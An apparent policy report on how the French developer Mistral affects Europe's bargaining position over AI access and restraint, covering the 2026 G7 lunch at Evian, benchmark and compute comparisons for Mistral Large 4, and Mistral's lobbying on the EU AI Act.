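Europe's share is (100 + Europe's fallback − the American fallback) / 2, so each point added to Europe's fallback raises its share by half a point. Mistral should get credit only for what it adds to the alternatives. If Chinese open-weight models that Europeans can already download give them a fallback of 25, a Mistral model that raises it to 30 adds just 2.5 points to Europe's share.

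Europe can gain as much by making a failure to agree worse for the United States as by making it better for itself, and it doesn't need Mistral for that. AI Frontiers suggests building data centres that American developers would want to rent. Anthropic was so short of computing capacity in May that it agreed to pay a rival, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for it. A company that depends on European computing, staff and revenue has a reason to lobby Washington against the next cut-off. Macron may have had something similar in mind with China. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told Fortune (2026) that Macron was trying to play China off against the United States "to create some leverage".

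Mistral can still make these other threats more believable. At the G7 summit, Macron warned that American AI firms could lose value if their government switched off access. They would lose value because customers left, and customers need another supplier, such as Mistral, to switch to.

### Nvidia's chips and other people's money

The invented fallback of 30 depends on Mistral not needing American consent. Mistral trained Large 4 on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government has restricted exports of such chips before. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put much of eastern Europe in a lower tier for chip access than western Europe.

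An order of that kind against France would delay Mistral's next model, but it would not stop the chips already running in Mistral's data centres or affect the models that customers have downloaded. As American models improved, Mistral's existing models would become a worse substitute for them each month. Mistral therefore protects Europe quite well in a dispute lasting three weeks, but poorly in one lasting three years.

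Nvidia depends on Europe in turn, because its most advanced chips require ASML's machines. Mensch likes to stress this mutual dependence, and Europe might well use it in a serious dispute. But it is ASML and the Dutch government that can withhold those machines, and they could do so even if Mistral did not exist.

Foreign capital is a smaller worry than foreign chips. Investing in Mistral did not give Samsung, Nvidia or BlackRock the power to shut it down. The June order worked because Anthropic is an American company bound by American export law, regardless of its shareholders' nationality.

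Investors could matter when Mistral next needs money, though, because a US administration that wanted to weaken the company might press American funds not to invest. Mistral would have trouble replacing that money from European sources alone, given what its competitors spend. Meta planned $125 billion of capital investment for 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and AI Frontiers noted that Meta's models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral's September round was far smaller, although the company called it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company.

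France's wider plans for AI also rely on foreign money. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Japanese group SoftBank has promised up to €75 billion for data centres in France, and that the Canadian asset manager Brookfield is increasing its own investment. The AI and Digital Council thinks such data centres may give France some leverage over Washington. But it warns that they would not prevent a shutdown of American services, and that they will do little for European independence if American companies take most of the capacity.

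### The lunch at Evian

Five days after the order, on 17 June, Macron brought together the G7 leaders and about a dozen heads of AI companies in Evian-les-Bains. *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the French presidency had published the guest list and that Macron had personally invited OpenAI's Sam Altman. Trump came with his secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury. Mensch attended for Mistral, as did Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Demis Hassabis for Google DeepMind, and executives from Meta and Salesforce. The other guests came from Canada's Cohere, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Britain's Synthesia, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and India's Sarvam AI.

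The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, described the executives as "quasi-diplomatic players, almost on a level with national leaders". On this view, a country without an AI company has one fewer person to speak for it in the talks. A company head can put a subject on the agenda, contradict a competitor's technical claim on the spot, and tell his government afterwards what the others seemed ready to concede.

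Mensch appears to have used the opportunity. He told POLITICO (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026) that the leaders had approached the suspension through the interdependence of supply chains rather than "head-on". He had argued that preserving this interdependence was very important for keeping the new global economy stable. The argument was self-interested, since Mistral buys American chips, but it was also a fair description of Europe's position.

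Amodei and Hassabis wanted a coalition led by the United States to shape international rules for AI, according to people who spoke to CNBC. In their account, relayed by The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Carney agreed that the United States could lead. Amodei also proposed that members share access to advanced models and trade in chips while excluding China. Altman asked for an international forum to set standards for testing models and provide impartial analysis of their risks.

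Mensch was suspicious of the American companies' enthusiasm for standards. He told POLITICO that a country can become "unassailable" abroad "by owning the standards and enforcing them". If every government required the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic already run, for example, those two companies would have little to change and everyone else would have to catch up. European officials would benefit from hearing this objection early. But Mensch raised it with a reporter after the lunch, and it is unclear whether he also raised it with Trump.

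Mistral did not get the seat through its technical standing. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) notes that the host included leading AI companies from every G7 member. Neither Synthesia, which makes AI video, nor Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, competes with OpenAI in large general-purpose models. Germany and Italy each had a company there without having a near-frontier developer. France was also the host, but the G7 presidency passes to the United States in 2027, and Trump will not have to invite Mensch.

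The lunch produced no binding commitments. In their written statement, the G7 (2026) leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information. Bitter adds that they agreed on data sharing, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models. Macron announced a platform on which "a couple of democracies" would define standards, with a ministerial meeting planned for September. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) judged that France had achieved as much at the summit as anyone could expect, but that this was well short of what the world needs.

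The leaders also discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to advanced American models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). A diplomat told Bloomberg that Macron had planned to push for European access by this route (*Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). The other Europeans were also conciliatory. Von der Leyen said that Europe and the United States should work together on AI, and the EU avoided making a fuss about its citizens' loss of access.

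Macron publicly called the American order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, pleaded with the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026).

Governments with a good fallback don't usually have to plead, and Macron's promise of more money suggests he thought a European substitute still had to be built. There is also no sign that European pressure brought the models back. AI Frontiers had expected the controls to end soon anyway, because they also locked out the foreign engineers that American developers depend on.

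### A product for other middle-sized countries

Many governments outside Europe also worry about depending on Washington or Beijing, and Mistral hopes to sell to them. Its co-founder Lacroix told a conference in June that the company is "seen as more neutral" because it is European, Fortune (2026) reported. The day after the Evian lunch, Mensch met India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, in Paris to discuss AI that foreigners cannot control, according to New Kerala's *Mistral AI CEO Arthur Mensch Discusses Sovereign AI Partnership with PM Modi* (2026). Mistral earns about 20 percent of its revenue from public-sector contracts, and Mensch has praised Luxembourg, where the company is introducing its services across central government, Paperjam reports.

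Customers of this kind could add to Europe's weight by helping to pay for training, which would improve the substitute. They could also join Europe in threatening to leave American suppliers, and a joint departure would hurt those suppliers more than Europe's alone. In the invented bargain, suppose Mistral has already raised Europe's fallback to 30. If such a group lowers the American fallback from 40 to 30, Europe's share rises from 45 to 50.

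Other companies are competing for the same customers. Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reports that Cohere, which bought the German developer Aleph Alpha earlier in 2026, went to Evian to extend its partnerships to all G7 countries. Canada is promoting its own coalition. India, home to Sarvam AI, proposed a $5 billion fund for domestic AI after the June order. Stanciuc's *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (2026) reports that even within the EU, critics think one French champion is not enough to base a common policy on.

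The countries in such a group don't have to agree about AI risk either. India could run its tax offices on Mistral's models and still vote against a limit on training compute. These loyalties are loose, as Carney showed when he urged countries on Sunday to diversify away from American AI and then, by CNBC's account, accepted American leadership of an AI coalition on Wednesday.

### Staying outside an agreement on restraint

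So far Mistral has been valuable for helping Europe, or a group of countries, do without American products. It may also be able to undermine an international agreement, which bears more directly on AI risk. If the United States and China agreed to stop training models above a certain size, a developer in a country that had not signed could keep going, catch up, and win the customers who wanted something better. American and Chinese companies would soon ask why they were holding back. To prevent this, the two governments would have to bring Europe into the agreement, and Europe could ask for something in return.

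How much Europe could ask for in return for joining a pause would depend on the pause's length. If Mistral kept training while the leading developers stopped, they would still be ahead after a pause shorter than its lag behind them, but a longer one could let Mistral become the most advanced developer in the world. Open weights would make this worse for the signatories, because people in their own countries could download whatever Mistral trained.

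Paris could plausibly take this position. In its note on the June order, the AI and Digital Council attributed the talk of catastrophic AI risk to a strategy by large American companies to keep the most advanced technology in a few hands. It also said that scientists were far from agreeing on the danger. Officials who believe this would see themselves as protecting open competition from a cartel, not as spoiling anything. Mensch's own refusal to slow down would make their threat more believable.

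The threat is much harder for the EU as a whole to use, because von der Leyen can't easily threaten to wreck the kind of agreement she is asking for. The United States could also respond by stopping Nvidia's sales to Mistral, and a serious agreement on restraint would probably restrict chips for outsiders anyway.

Europe would also have to show that it could make Mistral comply with an agreement, which would be hard for any model whose weights people had already downloaded. Being able to undermine an agreement would not make Washington and Beijing want one. At best, it would get Europe consulted about an agreement they already wanted.

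### When failure harms everyone

If talks over access and trade fail, each side falls back on its own alternatives, and Mistral improves Europe's. It offers Europe less protection if talks over AI risk fail. If a model escapes human control or helps someone make a dangerous virus, a hospital in Lyon suffers whether it bought its software from Mistral or OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement from November, calls the risks of frontier models "inherently global" and states that no state or company can manage all of them alone.

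Mistral does not make the consequences of failure milder for Europe. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, since a good domestic model could help Europeans fix their software before hackers attacked it.

A stronger fallback could even make a deal less likely. In the invented bargain, raising Europe's fallback from 10 to 30 increased its share but reduced the two sides' combined gain from agreeing from 50 to 30. Suppose that fights with their own companies and difficult votes in parliament would reduce that gain by 40. A deal would then leave the two sides 10 better off if Europe's fallback were 10, but 10 worse off if it were 30.

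In a trade negotiation that would be no great loss, because Europe would still have a decent substitute. In talks on restraint, Europe's extra 20 points would be Mistral's sales and jobs, while the harm from unrestrained development would fall on everyone. A finance ministry can count the sales this year, but nobody can confidently estimate the harm. A government that gave more weight to the figure it could measure might turn down an agreement it badly needed.

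Mistral could still strengthen Europe's position in risk talks if Washington linked those talks to access to American models. At Evian, the same people discussed both subjects at one meal. Under a "trusted partners" scheme, the United States could offer its best models to countries that accepted American safety standards. If Europe had adequate models of its own, it could refuse that offer and insist on helping to write the standards. But it would have to want different standards enough to go without the best American models for a while, and in June European leaders were mainly trying to get those models back.

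## How far Mistral is behind the leading developers, and whether that matters

Sceptics say European leaders wanted the American models back so badly in June because Mistral's were not good enough to replace them. They also doubt that Mistral's engineers, who have never built one of the most capable models, can tell officials what such a model will do. On this view, Mistral is too far behind to give Europe either insight or bargaining power.

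The sceptics could be right about Mistral's value for Europe's bargaining weight but wrong about its value for technical advice, which depends less on the quality of Mistral's models.

### Mistral Large 4

According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), Mistral's most capable model, Large 4, has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, or 52 billion counting the layers that turn text into numbers and back. In this design, called a mixture of experts, the model contains sets of 128 small networks and sends each token through four of them plus one that always takes part. This lets a developer store a lot in the model without running all of it on every word. Large 4 accepts text and images, up to a million tokens at a time.

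Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the training took roughly two months, and rounds Mistral's 3,800 Nvidia chips up to 4,000.

### Why the score fell from 38 to 25

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests into one score, its Intelligence Index. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview of Large 4 scored 38, behind open-weight models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. By the end of October, the same preview's score was 25, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), which AI agents wrote from a French trade publication's report.

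The model had not become worse, but on 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 of the index with version 5, which has harder tests. In one new test, FrontierCode 2.0, an agent changes a real software project and is graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the result. Another, Terminal-Bench-Science, consists of 70 scientific research tasks. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60 percent of the index, so developers have less chance to train on the answers, deliberately or by accident.

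Le Fil IA reports that twelve open-weight models lost between 12 and 16 points, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Difficulty must explain a good part of the fall, even if the open-weight developers had also trained on the old answers. The gap between open and closed models is widest on Terminal-Bench-Science and on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists neither as private. A middling model can score almost as well as the best one on easy tests, which is why in September Artificial Analysis (2026) had already dropped a science test that the leading models had more or less mastered.

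Scores from different versions are not comparable. The preview was 20 points behind Opus 5.5 on version 4.3 and 33 behind on version 5. The released weights, which had three more weeks of training, score 26 on version 5.0.1, a minor revision, according to Maier.

| Model | Developer | Score on version 5 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | 58 | Closed |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | 57 | Closed |
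| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, US | 50 | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 46 | Open since 4 November |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic, US | 36 | Closed |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 32 | Open |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 32 | Open |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26 | Open since 29 October |

Large 4 scores less than half as much as Opus 5.5 and ten points below Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. The index may slightly understate Large 4's ability, because the tests are mainly in English and mostly text-based. Mistral trained the model on more than 160 languages and reports that some of its best results are on images.

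Coding is a relative strength. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, partly because it scored 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just ahead of GLM-5.3's 40. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored 67 percent on that test in Artificial Analysis' own runs, and Moonshot released that model's weights six days after Mistral released Large 4's. In a blind comparison published by Mistral, graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's in 64 percent of cases, but preferred Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's in 78 percent.

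### The gap in months

A gap in points does not show how long Mistral would need to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay in days, using a separate Artificial Analysis scale designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177.

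Raschka's figures are for the open-weight leaders, and Large 4 isn't one of them, but Ergo's result helps to set a minimum for Mistral's lag. Ergo has reached the level of Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Fable 5 was still ahead of its open-weight rivals at the start of September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and several open-weight models beat Large 4's preview in October. Large 4 has therefore probably not reached Fable 5's general level, which would put Mistral more than six months behind. The gap could be a good deal larger, and there is no sound basis for an upper limit.

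The delay also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights and 93 days behind a month later, because the model had not changed. Mistral will fall further behind in the same way until it releases a better model.

### Cybersecurity

Mistral does best in cybersecurity. The preview of Large 4 scored 82 percent on CyberGym-E2E, which Mistral called the highest result of any model. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the released version scored 79 percent, level with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

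The test uses real memory-safety bugs in open-source software, which let a program read or overwrite memory it should not. Reproducing a bug means triggering it on purpose, which is also the first step of an attack. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra therefore refuse and score near zero, regardless of their skill. Refusals may also explain why the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 29 percent while its lighter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, scored 74 percent.

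A defender who can only get the public version of a closed model may well be better off with Large 4. But the result doesn't show that Mistral has overtaken Anthropic or OpenAI in capability.

On Artificial Analysis's broader Cyber Index, Large 4 scores 51 percent, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56. The research group Epoch AI has its own cyber index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, scores where the closed leaders stood six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scores only 36 percent on the Artificial Analysis index, so the two indexes measure different things. Mistral could be about half a year behind on cyber too, but the evidence is thin.

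### An estimate of the training compute

The reported length of the training run makes it possible to estimate whether Large 4 passed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

Two months are about 5.2 million seconds, so 3,800 chips provide roughly 2 × 10^10 chip-seconds. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, so the cluster could have performed 4.9 × 10^25 operations at full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster, the total is 2 × 10^25, which is twice the threshold.

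| Case | Chips | Days | Share of full speed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,800 | 50 | 25% | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Middle | 3,800 | 60 | 40% | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| High | 4,000 | 70 | 50% | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

The share of full speed at which the chips ran is the least certain input. Over 60 days, the total would miss the threshold only if that share were below about 20 percent. Mixture-of-experts models often run below 40 percent, because the chips spend time sending tokens to experts on other chips. Mistral may have used a number format with fewer digits, which roughly doubles the chips' top speed and would raise the estimate.

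The middle case of 2 × 10^25 operations seems too high when compute is estimated from parameters and tokens instead. With that much compute, Large 4 could have been trained on nearly 70 trillion tokens, well above what open-weight developers reported for their training data in 2025. Mistral's chips may have run at less than 40 percent of their peak speed, or may have spent part of the two months on reinforcement learning or other work.

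The three weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview probably added no more than a few times 10^24 operations, since the same cluster was also serving the preview to users. Large 4 is therefore likely to be above the threshold, though not by much. If Mistral has given the AI Office a total, that figure should replace this estimate.

Crossing the threshold does not put Large 4 near the leaders, since even GPT-4 is in the same legal category.

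### Mensch's reply

Mensch disputes that Mistral is far behind. On 29 September he told CNBC that the American laboratories' lead was "not extremely large" and that he expected Mistral's next-generation model to close the gap "very significantly" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He pointed out that Mistral had been raising money for the computing power that larger models need.

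Mistral previewed Large 4 a week later. If Mensch meant that model, the test results do not support his claim, because the released version is 32 points behind a model Anthropic had already released. If he meant a successor paid for with the September investment, it is too early to tell. Mistral trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, so more money should help, but its competitors are also buying chips.

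His case is stronger if the lead is measured by what customers notice. A bank that uses AI to sort letters may see no difference between Large 4 and Opus 5.5. Governments want more from Mistral than routine work like this, and the gap matters more to them in some uses than in others.

### Understanding how training works

The gap matters least when Mistral's engineers explain how developers train models. Their knowledge of under-reported compute would be just as useful if their model scored 10 points lower on a benchmark. Even being a year behind would do little harm, because the basic arithmetic of chips and electricity changes slowly. Their lack of experience with very large clusters is a bigger limitation.

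Mistral will also only stay useful to officials in this way if it keeps training large models from scratch. It could save a lot of money by downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro and adapting it for European customers, who might even get a better product. But its staff would gradually lose the experience that makes them useful.

### Foreseeing new dangers

A six-month delay is much more serious when officials want early warning. Suppose a leading developer's internal model becomes able to break into the control systems of power stations in January, and the developer starts selling it in March. If Mistral is six months behind the public models, its model would reach the same level in September. European officials who relied on Mistral would see the danger six months after the leading developer's customers and eight months after its staff.

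A public laboratory that wants to know what criminals could soon run on their own machines should test the best Chinese open-weight models first. Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead of Mistral's Large 4 and anyone can download it, so testing it would give an earlier warning.

The gap is especially wide in science, where officials worry about help with biological weapons. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra completed 63 percent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench-Science. The best open-weight model at the time completed 13 percent, and most others scored below 10 percent. The tasks involve ordinary research and don't test weapons knowledge, but testing a model that cannot carry out research shows little about how much a capable one could contribute to a weapons project.

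All these comparisons also leave out models that the leading developers have not released. Constantin reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI's staff could study what had gone wrong with it, but Mistral's staff had no access to the model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score with private models well before the public could see it, so the real delay may be longer than his figures.

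American officials, to whom Anthropic has promised early access to its future models, may know about an ability that no European company has seen.

### Replacing lost access

How well Large 4 can replace an American model depends on how long and difficult the work is. The evaluator METR measures models by the length of the tasks they complete in half of attempts, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. From METR's data, Mozilla estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. By that estimate, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla concluded that either kind is adequate for tasks of less than eight hours.

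If the same formula holds for Mistral, a six-month delay means that Large 4 can handle tasks a little under half as long as the leading closed models can. With a one-year delay, they would be less than a quarter as long. In either case, it can still summarise a file, translate a letter or answer a routine question from a citizen. But a ministry that had given an American agent a week's work on its tax software would struggle to replace it with Large 4. Mistral's model is a fairly good substitute for what most public administrations do with AI today, but the gap will matter more as they hand over longer jobs.

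A government must also be able to run the substitute. Mistral offers a compressed version of Large 4 that fits on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, Stanciuc writes, which a ministry or a large hospital could own. But Nolan reports that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability, and LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the running cost the model's biggest flaw. Mistral says it has since made the model's most thorough reasoning mode 50 percent more efficient.

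The licence is another limitation. Maier explains that customers may run and modify the model freely, but a company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to offer it as a service. European cloud providers would be wise to sign such agreements before a crisis.

Mistral's larger problem is that Europeans have other substitutes. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much more capable, and a European administration can run it on its own machines without sending data to China. Mistral's Pierre Stock questions whether Chinese models can be trusted, and told Nolan that someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. That is a real concern for a defence ministry, but Stock's company sells competing models, and he gave no example of a Chinese model that does this.

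Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December weakened Mistral's position further. Europeans who distrust Chinese models can now download an American one that is probably better than Large 4. The US government cannot take back copies they have already downloaded, but it could stop Amazon from releasing the next version. Mistral's advantage over Ergo is therefore the prospect of future models that the US government does not control. A buyer who wants only the best Western model available today may have little reason to choose Large 4.

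Cyberdefence is the only field where Large 4 might be better than what a customer has lost, because it does work that the public closed models refuse. But it would be a poor replacement for the models European governments most wanted in June, the less restricted ones that Anthropic offers to trusted organisations.

### Undermining an agreement

If American and Chinese companies stopped training more capable models now, Mistral would probably need more than six months to match the models they already sell, and longer to match their unreleased ones. The U.S. and Chinese governments could therefore ignore Mistral during a three-month pause, but not during one lasting several years.

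An agreement might instead limit the compute used in each training run, in which case Mistral's small cluster would matter more than its scores. If the limit were 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, Mistral's 3,800 chips would need about ten months to exceed it, running at 40 percent of full speed. Exceeding a limit of 10^27 in half a year would take more than 60,000 such chips. Mistral has money to expand, but an order that large would be hard to hide from Nvidia or the US government.

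Mistral could shorten the wait by continuing to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public. It would then start about three months behind the leading public models instead of more than six. But any company with enough chips in a country outside the agreement could do the same. Washington and Beijing would have to bring those countries into the agreement too, and Europe would have less claim to special concessions.

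## What Mistral lobbied for and what the law became

European governments were listening to Mistral before it had a model to sell. In the summer of 2023, the company was a few months old and had about 20 employees, while the EU was deciding which legal duties, if any, to place on developers of large models. Mistral wanted as few as possible and has kept asking for lighter rules since, with mixed results.

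### Parliament's position and Mensch's objection

The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions (Mondaq, 2023). It called large general-purpose models "foundation models". Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that Parliament wrote a separate article for these models instead of classifying them as high-risk by default, a label that would have brought the Act's heaviest duties.

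Inside Privacy (2023) describes the version of that article that Parliament's committees agreed in May. It would have required developers to show, through design, testing and analysis, that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to check their data for bias, register the model in an EU database and write extensive documentation for companies building on it. Developers of models that generate text or images would have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

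The duties applied to foundation models of any size, so a start-up's first release would have needed the same risk analysis as GPT-4. Parts of that analysis would have been hard for any developer, because there is no accepted way to measure a model's foreseeable effect on the rule of law, although developers can test whether it writes working malware.

Mensch argued that the law should not regulate models at all. At a conference in October 2023, he compared them to a programming language, which people can use to write good or bad software, and said that whoever built an application was responsible for its safety (Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023)). He repeated the argument in a statement on 16 November, which the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," Mensch wrote. He pointed out that governments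 ban malware without regulating the programming language C.

The comparison works well for ordinary uses. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications knows who the applicants are and what happens to those it rejects, while the model's developer knows neither. But the comparison works badly for the most serious dangers. Someone who cannot program can do little with C, but a language model may write malware for them, even if no company has built an application on top of it.

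Mensch also made narrower requests in a podcast that month. He asked regulators to focus on the most powerful models and opposed mandatory disclosure of training data, according to *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI in the EU* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University. Wang also found that Mistral held three closed meetings with members of the European Parliament in October, mainly about the treatment of open-source AI. The requests about the most powerful models and open-source AI were more successful than the demand not to regulate models.

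### Cédric O and the way to Macron

Cédric O was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. That year he told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation", and that he would accept different rules in Europe and the United States if that was the result. By the summer of 2023 he was working against the rules Parliament wanted. Social Europe reports that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer and put O in charge of EU relations.

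He also worked with René Obermann, the chair of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the venture fund La Famiglia, to start an open letter signed by about 150 European companies. The letter warned that Parliament's text would burden developers with "disproportionate compliance costs" and drive innovation out of Europe. In his own article, O wrote that the text "de facto prohibits" European language models from emerging, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*.

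O left office before ChatGPT appeared, so his opinion may have changed as the technology did. He also had a lot of money at stake. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. The group also says France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues or own shares in technology companies after he left office. It does not report that the authority found he had broken these conditions.

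His new job drew criticism. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, told O in an argument on X that former office-holders should stay out of political activities related to their old portfolios (Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). French senators also objected to what they saw as a conflict of interest.

They were partly concerned about the committee on generative AI that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up in 2023. O and Mensch both sat on it, so two of its members had a stake in Mistral. Meta, Google, Renault and the software company Dassault Systèmes also had people on the committee. The French government was taking advice on AI from companies that would have to follow the rules it was negotiating, and from others that planned to buy their products.

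Mistral had little trouble reaching senior officials elsewhere. Its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital policy department, just over two months after the company was founded. Macron invited Mistral and Dust, another French AI start-up, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had never said something one week and seen the head of state announce a policy based on it the next. Polu was not speaking for Mistral, but his remark suggests that Macron was receptive to his guests.

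### The November paper and the December deal

By October 2023, negotiators from Parliament and the member states were moving towards two levels of obligations, with outside vetting for "very capable" models. France, Germany and Italy stopped them when, according to Wang, they opposed any binding rules for foundation models at a meeting of national officials on 9 November. Parliament's team ended the next negotiating session early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he thought the chance of a law was "maybe 0% or 10%".

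The three governments were in a strong position because they needed only one ally to block the law in the Council, where governments vote. Blocking a law there takes at least four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population, and France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent between them. Parliament also had little time, because an election was due in June 2024.

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would publish a model card, a short document giving details such as the model's number of parameters, intended use, known limitations and results on tests for bias and security. A public body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, and the governments would consider them only if developers repeatedly broke the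 code and failed to correct the problem. The governments rejected a separate tier of duties for the most capable models.

The paper's justification for this was that the risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself", which was almost exactly Mensch's argument. A parliamentary official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Voss, a conservative who had earlier resisted strict rules for systems like ChatGPT, rejected it. He said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, all of which Parliament was already asking for.

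The Commission offered a compromise, and in December the negotiators agreed to something close to it. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reports that codes of conduct stayed in the text but would complement the legal duties instead of replacing them. The text also kept additional duties on evaluation, systemic risk and cybersecurity for the most capable models.

| Issue | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | The AI Act |
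|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Extensive, for every foundation model | A model card for every foundation model | Required for general-purpose models, with an exemption for many open ones |
| Assessing and reducing risks | Every foundation model | Left to codes of conduct | Only models with systemic risk |
| Heavier duties for the most capable models | No separate level | Rejected | Yes, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
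| Open models | No exemption | Not mentioned | Lighter duties unless they pose systemic risk |
| Penalties | Yes | None at first | Fines, since August 2026 |

Parliament lost the risk analysis it had wanted for every model, along with most of the outside checks and fundamental-rights assessments. A legal commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) called the minimum duties for ordinary models "extremely weak" and estimated that only GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two others were above the threshold for the stricter duties.

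The governments also lost their main points, since the Act has binding duties and a separate level for the most capable models. The threshold for that level became stricter in the last weeks of talks. Wang reports that the Commission's November compromise set it at 10^26 operations and that the negotiators lowered it to 10^25. Mistral Large 4 is probably subject to the heavier duties today, but would almost certainly be exempt if the threshold had stayed at 10^26.

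The final law is closer to Mensch's narrower requests than to either side's opening position. It focuses on the most powerful models and has lighter rules for open ones. Mensch did not get what he wanted on training data, because every provider must publish a summary of it.

### "Perfectly manageable"

Mensch told Le Monde in early 2024 that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us", though he still objected to having to reveal business secrets. Jonas Andrulis, the head of the German developer Aleph Alpha, said that much work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line".

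In February 2024, while Parliament was preparing its final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner. Microsoft invested €15 million, and Mistral agreed to train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. This was embarrassing for Mistral, which had asked for lighter rules so that Europe would not depend on American technology. French and German officials had used up some of their political influence to support it as a European champion, and the partnership came only two months after the deal on the law in Brussels.

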